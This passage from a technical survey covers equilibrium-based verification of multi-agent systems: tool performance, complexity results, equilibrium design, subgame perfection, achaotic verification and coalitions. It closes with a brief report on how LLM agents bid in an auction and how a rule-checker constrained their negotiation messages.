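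VITAMIN added its module for rule-based strategies in late 2025, and ATL\*AS appeared the same year. MCMAS-SL[1G] still ran well enough then to serve as a baseline for ATL\*AS. The evidence for the tools that decide pure equilibria is older. LSV offers PRALINE 1.3 for download, and the comparison between PRALINE and EVE dates from 2020. EVE's source code is public, but an engineer who relies on either tool may have to maintain it.

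### What limits the size of a system

In the published tests with LTL goals, the tools for pure equilibria reached their limits at four to eight players. The number of states is a poor predictor of this limit. The replica-control model with eight processes has only 9 states but 1,280 transitions, because EVE's figures count each joint move separately. Each additional process adds one state and more than doubles the number of joint moves.

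The gossip protocol grows faster. With n servers it has 2ⁿ states and 3ⁿ transitions, since a server has two options when it handles clients and one when it gossips. Going from seven servers to eight triples the number of transitions, from 2,187 to 6,561, but multiplies EVE's time for the existence question by 23. If that growth continued, even a computer ten times as fast would not finish the nine-server case within two hours.

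Tools can handle much larger state spaces when there are few players. PRISM-games computed an equilibrium for a three-player communication protocol with 3,334,681 states in 52 minutes. It treated two of the players as one coalition, and the model had only about five transitions per state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that solving the one-shot games takes most of the time, so the number of choices in each state affects the running time more than it does in turn-based games.

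Long temporal formulas are the other main cause of growth. Gutierrez and colleagues tested two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid and checked whether some equilibrium keeps them from colliding. Enlarging the grid from 4 × 4 to 5 × 5 increased the average number of states from 40 to 94, but the average time rose from 1.6 to 22.5 seconds. The model stores positions in binary, and a fifth row and column require an extra bit for each coordinate. The formula for "the robots are in the same place" compares positions bit by bit, so the extra bits made it longer and its automaton much slower to build. Going from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 requires no extra bit, and the time rose only to 32.3 seconds.

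The same effect appears in tests of ATL\*AS. One experiment kept the model at about a thousand states and used formulas that required a counter to reach a growing list of values in order. With 19 or more values, every program tested for translating the formula into an automaton ran out of resources, even for finite runs. With a short formula, ATL\*AS handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half.

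Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the compact system description into a parity game. An engineer whose model is too large can therefore often gain more by shortening the formulas or combining components into fewer players than by removing states. In the grid example, a single variable that records whether the robots have collided would replace the comparison of every bit.

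## How an equilibrium-based verdict can mislead

A tool can give a correct answer and still mislead an engineer about how the system will behave. The answer covers only equilibria under the preferences the engineer wrote down, and real components may do something else.

### Several equilibria, some of them bad

In the repeated router network with hidden requests, all three players win in one equilibrium and only B wins in another. A "yes" to E-Nash shows that some equilibrium satisfies the property, but the components may still settle on one that violates it. A "no" to A-Nash for the same property signals this risk.

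Bhaduri studies two conditions for a good equilibrium. The social-welfare condition requires at least k winners. The Pareto condition requires that no play, whether or not an equilibrium produces it, has all the same winners and at least one more. The table gives the published results.

| Each player's goal | Constrained existence | At least k winners | Pareto-optimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
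| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in polynomial time with NP queries |
| Büchi | P-complete | in P | in P |
| Parity | complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries | NP-hard, in the same class | in polynomial time with NP queries |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the last column, each NP query may depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the class is at least as large as the one with parallel queries.

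Requiring k winners never raises the complexity class above that of constrained existence. For most goals, the algorithm only has to count the winners on the lasso it guesses, instead of comparing them with fixed bounds. The problem can still be as hard as with fixed bounds. For safety goals, Bhaduri gives each variable of a formula two players, one who wants to avoid "true" and one who wants to avoid "false". With n variables, at least n of these players lose on every play, and exactly n lose only if the play follows a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula.

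The proofs for the Pareto condition have gaps. The algorithm finds the largest number of winners in any equilibrium and then looks for a play with more. Suppose a game has one equilibrium, in which only player 1 wins, and players 2 and 3 win together on some other play. If player 1 can never win alongside anyone else, the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, but the algorithm rejects it because the other play has more winners. The hardness proofs for reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals use games in which every play is an equilibrium outcome. Such a game always has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so the answer does not depend on the formula the game encodes. The proof for Muller goals uses a turn-based game in which two players have opposite goals and a third shares the goal of one of them. This game always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal because the two opponents can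 never win together.

A program can avoid the problem with the algorithm by guessing an equilibrium lasso and then testing, for each loser, whether some play lets her win together with all the current winners. For safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, this test is a polynomial-time search of the graph, so the Pareto condition stays in the same complexity class as constrained existence. For Büchi goals, the largest sets of winners belong to whole components of the graph, and the program can run the constrained test for each of these sets. For reachability goals, the extra test is itself NP-complete, so the Pareto condition may be harder than constrained existence.

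### Changing the incentives

A good equilibrium is enough if the designer can tell every component to follow it. If not, she can try to change the payoffs so that the bad equilibria disappear. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023) call this equilibrium design in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. In their model, an outside principal with a limited budget chooses which players to reward in which states. The players maximise their mean payoff, including these rewards.

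In one example, two robots move on a grid that is three squares wide and two high. One shuttles between (0,0) and (2,1), the other between (2,0) and (0,1). Each move costs 1, and reaching the next corner earns 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either (1,0) or (1,1), and gives a net average of 1/2 per move. If the robots use different middle squares, they never meet. If both use (1,1), they can keep meeting there. Both patterns are equilibria, because neither robot can earn more by changing its route.

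Suppose the principal pays the first robot 1 for each visit to (1,0) and the second robot 1 for each visit to (1,1). Each robot averages 1 on its own route and 1/2 on the other, so in every equilibrium they keep to separate squares from some point on. This result depends on Gutierrez and colleagues' assumption that strategies are finite-state machines. With unlimited memory, the robots could keep meeting at ever longer intervals without lowering their long-run averages.

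Weak implementation is the design problem of deciding whether some reward scheme within the budget creates an equilibrium that satisfies a property P. Strong implementation requires a scheme under which all equilibria satisfy P and at least one exists, so that a scheme cannot succeed vacuously by leaving no equilibria.

| Property P | Weak implementation | Strong implementation |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
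| GR(1) | NP-complete | complete for NP with an NP solver |

Weak implementation is in the same complexity class as E-Nash for mean-payoff goals. Strong implementation with GR(1) properties is harder because the algorithm has to guess a scheme and then check all its equilibria. Requiring a minimum total payoff, or a minimum payoff for the worst-off player, does not change any of these classes. The choice between the two minimums affects fairness, since *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) points out that maximising the total may give the whole budget to one player.

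The schemes only add rewards, although Gutierrez and colleagues name taxes as another common incentive. With mean payoffs, a tax of 1 in one state creates the same incentives as a reward of 1 in every other state, because the resulting payoffs differ only by a constant. A designer who is allowed to tax can therefore sometimes get the same effect without a large budget.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

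Suppose player 1 can either stop the game, so that only player 2 wins, or let player 2 choose whether both win or both lose.

| Player 1 | Player 2's plan | Who wins | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | both lose | player 2 | yes |
| stops | both win | player 2 | no, player 1 would hand over |
| hands over | both lose | nobody | no, player 2 would change her plan |
| hands over | both win | both | yes |

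In the first row, player 1 stops because player 2 threatens to make both of them lose. If player 1 handed over anyway, player 2 would have no reason to carry out the threat. The property "player 1 wins" therefore fails the A-Nash test only because of an equilibrium that looks implausible.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history. Only the last row of the table meets this condition, so player 1 wins in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If E-Nash or A-Nash gives an unexpected answer, the engineer should check what the computed strategies do after a deviation. In an example from Brice, cars share a narrow car-park entrance, and all of them stop forever if one jumps the queue. No driver gains by jumping it, but the others are unlikely to give up their own journeys to punish someone who did.

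Brice's algorithms for turn-based games give each state a requirement, the payoff that the player who moves there will insist on. At first, this is the payoff she can guarantee against everyone else. Each later round recomputes it, allowing the others to punish her only in ways that meet their own requirements. This can rule out some threats and so raise her requirement. The requirements are final once a round leaves them all unchanged. For parity and mean-payoff goals, a play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it meets the final requirements of all the players who move along it.

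In the small game, player 1 can't guarantee a win at first, but player 2 can if she gets to choose. In the next round, player 2 may only choose "both win". Player 1 can then guarantee a win by handing over, so her requirement rises and stopping is no longer acceptable to her.

For parity goals, the requirements stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are states. In one of Brice's mean-payoff games, a requirement takes the values 1, 3/2, 7/4 and so on, and approaches 2 without ever reaching it. The algorithm for mean payoffs therefore guesses the final requirements and checks them.

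Brice obtains these results for constrained existence in turn-based games:

| Players' goals | Nash equilibria | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | in P | in NP; polynomial time is open |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Mean payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Discounted sum | at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem | the same |
| Energy | undecidable, but a search finds every "yes" | undecidable; whether a search can find every "yes" is open |

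For energy goals, searching through finite-memory strategies no longer works. A player may have to use exactly the right amount of a stored reserve to make a deviator lose without also losing. The reserve can be arbitrarily large, so no finite memory is enough.

Simultaneous moves make subgame perfection more demanding. If some history leads to a subgame without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, the whole game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the players would never reach that subgame.

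Nash equilibrium can still be the better assumption for components that cannot change their strategy during a run. A router with fixed firmware will punish a deviation whether or not this serves its owner, while a component that replans after every step might not.

### When no rational response exists

A stricter definition of rationality leaves fewer equilibria, and sometimes none. When none remain, a test that considers only rational responses vacuously passes every strategy. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos", because a component can pass by leaving the others with no rational response.

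His example is a turn-based mean-payoff game in which players 1 and 2 alternate. On her turn, each player can either leave, which ends their interaction, or pass the move to the other.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 leaves | 1 | 1 |
| player 2 leaves | 2 | 2 |
| they pass forever | 0 | 3 |

Suppose this game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 must always plan to leave at some later turn if player 2 does not. Otherwise, player 2 would pass forever, and player 1 would prefer to leave. But player 2 would leave just before player 1 does, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. Player 1 can therefore always get 2 by waiting, so she never has a reason to leave. This contradicts her plan, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

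We now add a player called Leader, the component under test, who has no choices and always receives 0. The requirement that Leader receive more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium nevertheless holds, because the game has no such equilibrium.

Brice's remedy, achaotic verification, considers only the responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. The test finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists and requires Leader to exceed the threshold in every equilibrium for that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. It is attained when both players plan to leave at their first opportunity, since player 1 then gets 1 but could get 2 by passing. Leader receives 0 here too, so the verdict is now correctly negative.

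For mean-payoff games with subgame-perfect responses, ordinary verification is coNP-complete, while achaotic verification is complete for polynomial time with NP queries. The achaotic algorithm finds the smallest ε by binary search, with one NP query per step, then uses one more query to look for a response that keeps Leader at or below the threshold. Brice proves that this ε can be written in polynomially many bits, so the search takes polynomially many steps. For Leader strategies given as finite-state machines, achaotic and ordinary verification agree in turn-based parity, energy and discounted-sum games, where rational responses always exist.

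The same idea gives a cautious answer for concurrent games in which each player wins or loses. If such a game has no pure equilibrium, the smallest ε is 1, because a deviation can gain at most 1, the difference between losing and winning. Every response then qualifies, so the component has to pass against all possible behaviour of the others. In the refereed version of matching pennies, the referee who always counts the round would no longer pass the test "the referee cancels the round".

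### Groups that deviate together

A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations by a single player that benefit that player. In the one-shot router network with visible requests, both devices can stay quiet in equilibrium because C would answer a lone request by granting the channel to the other device. If A asks anyway, A still loses, but B now wins and C loses. A company that owns both devices would therefore have reason to program A to ask.

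If the engineer knows who owns each device, she can merge A and B into one player who wins if either device gets the channel. No equilibrium of the new game ends in ok, since this player can always send a lone request and win under either grant.

When the groups are unknown, the definition of equilibrium has to account for those that might form. In Brenguier's robust equilibria, no group of up to k players can improve the payoff of any of its members, and no group of up to t players can reduce the payoff of anyone outside it. In the router network, the quiet equilibrium fails even for t = 1, because A alone can make C lose.

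Brice studies strong secure equilibria with protocols for exchanging goods in mind. In such an equilibrium, no group of any size can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. Suppose three agents keep exchanging items, and each acts as the intermediary when the other two trade. If one agent helps another cheat the third, the third stops trading with both. The helper gains nothing from the fraud and loses her future exchanges, so she has a reason to stay honest and the others don't have to trust her.

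The definition can also represent other assumptions about trust. An agent who always wins may join any attack because she can never suffer harm, while an agent who loses whenever anyone else suffers harm will never join one.

Brice looks for such an equilibrium with a deviator game similar to Brenguier's. Prover proposes each move in a turn-based game, and Challenger accepts it or makes a different one. The game records every player who has deviated. Challenger wins if all these players do at least as well as promised while another player does worse. If nobody deviates, Challenger wins only if the play fails to give the promised result.

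The set of deviators can only grow, whereas the set of suspects in the suspect game can only shrink. The deviator game is exponentially large, but an algorithm can solve it in polynomial memory by handling one set of deviators at a time. Deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given winners exists is PSPACE-complete for parity goals and EXPTIME-complete for goals described by parity automata.

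In earlier sections, an engineer could express a required property as the goal of an observer with no choices. That no longer works, because making the observer lose would count as harm. Brice's algorithm checks the property separately.

Many systems have no strong secure equilibrium. The one-shot router network has none, whether or not requests are visible. If a device receives the channel, C can give it to the other device instead without doing any worse itself. If the network ends in ok, either device can make C lose by changing its own request, and that device cannot do worse than it already does.

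The core, a notion from cooperative game theory, is a weaker requirement. Suppose each player either wins or loses. A profile is in the core unless some group of losers has a joint strategy that makes all of them win whatever everyone else does. The core is never empty. Take a largest group of players with a joint strategy that guarantees they all win, and let them play it. If some of the losers could also guarantee their own wins, the two groups together would form a larger group of this kind, which is impossible.

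The refereed version of matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium, but its core consists of all profiles in which the referee counts the round, so a verdict based on the core is not vacuous. But the core ignores gains that depend on what the others are currently doing. In the router network, all profiles that end in ok are in the core, even with hidden requests, because no device can guarantee itself the channel.

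### Wrong preferences and imperfect players

Every verdict so far takes the players' preferences as given. Consider again the router that alternates its grants in the repeated network, so that both devices keep receiving the channel in every equilibrium. Suppose B's real goal is only to stop A from receiving it. If A keeps receiving the channel, B can gain by copying A's planned choices, which sends the network to ok every time. If A does not, A can gain by choosing the opposite of B's planned choices. The network then has no equilibrium, so the router passes the test only vacuously.

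If the engineer knows a component's goals but not their order of importance, she can use the subset preorder. If she knows nothing about the goals, she can make the component indifferent to the result, as Brice does with the player Demon. An indifferent component can follow any strategy in equilibrium, so A-Nash covers all its strategies. The alternating router passes this test too, because A can respond to any fixed strategy of B's by choosing the opposite action.

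But the test assumes that A knows B's strategy and responds to it, so it does not cover a hostile B that predicts A's choices. If a component might be malicious, the engineer has to check that the others have a strategy that works against everything that component could do.

Equilibrium analysis in general is open to objection because it makes the same assumption about knowledge. A player's equilibrium strategy need only be optimal against the particular strategies of the others, and the definition doesn't explain how the players come to know these strategies or agree on one equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can also take doubly exponential time with LTL goals, so independent components are unlikely to find one on their own.

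These objections are weaker if the designer computes the strategies and distributes them as a protocol, because the components then only have to execute finite-state machines. But an equilibrium does not ensure that the system tolerates faults. In PRALINE's power-control example, a fault that raises one phone's power triggers the punishment, and both phones get lower payoffs from then on. An engineer can find such problems by adding faults to the computed machines and running an ordinary model checker.

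Players may also miss small gains. To allow for this, the engineer can check a payoff guarantee against all ε-equilibria instead of only exact ones. Brice shows that the constrained existence problem for subgame-perfect equilibria in turn-based mean-payoff games remains NP-complete with this tolerance, even when ε is part of the input.

Experiments with language models show that components with the same incentives can behave very differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, so an agent does not have to predict their behaviour, as it would in most equilibria. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of its trials, although its bids were usually close. The auction still allocated the item efficiently every time, even though one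 model rarely followed the predicted strategy exactly.

Albayaydh and Zhao know of no earlier work that connects formal verification with negotiation protocols for such agents. Their software checks each message against the rules of the protocol before the other agent receives it. They use this check rather than a model checker because they want a method fast enough for live systems. In their bargaining experiments, the check made the results of both models less variable. Such a check can stop an agent from breaking the rules, but it does not prove what agents will do within them.

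How much rationality to assume also depends on how serious a failure would be. Brice contrasts his example of a self-driving car with a hospital lift, which must reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. An engineer can assume rationality for some requirements of a system and not for others. For hospital robots, she might require that no run contains a collision, and use equilibria only to check that every ward keeps receiving deliveries.
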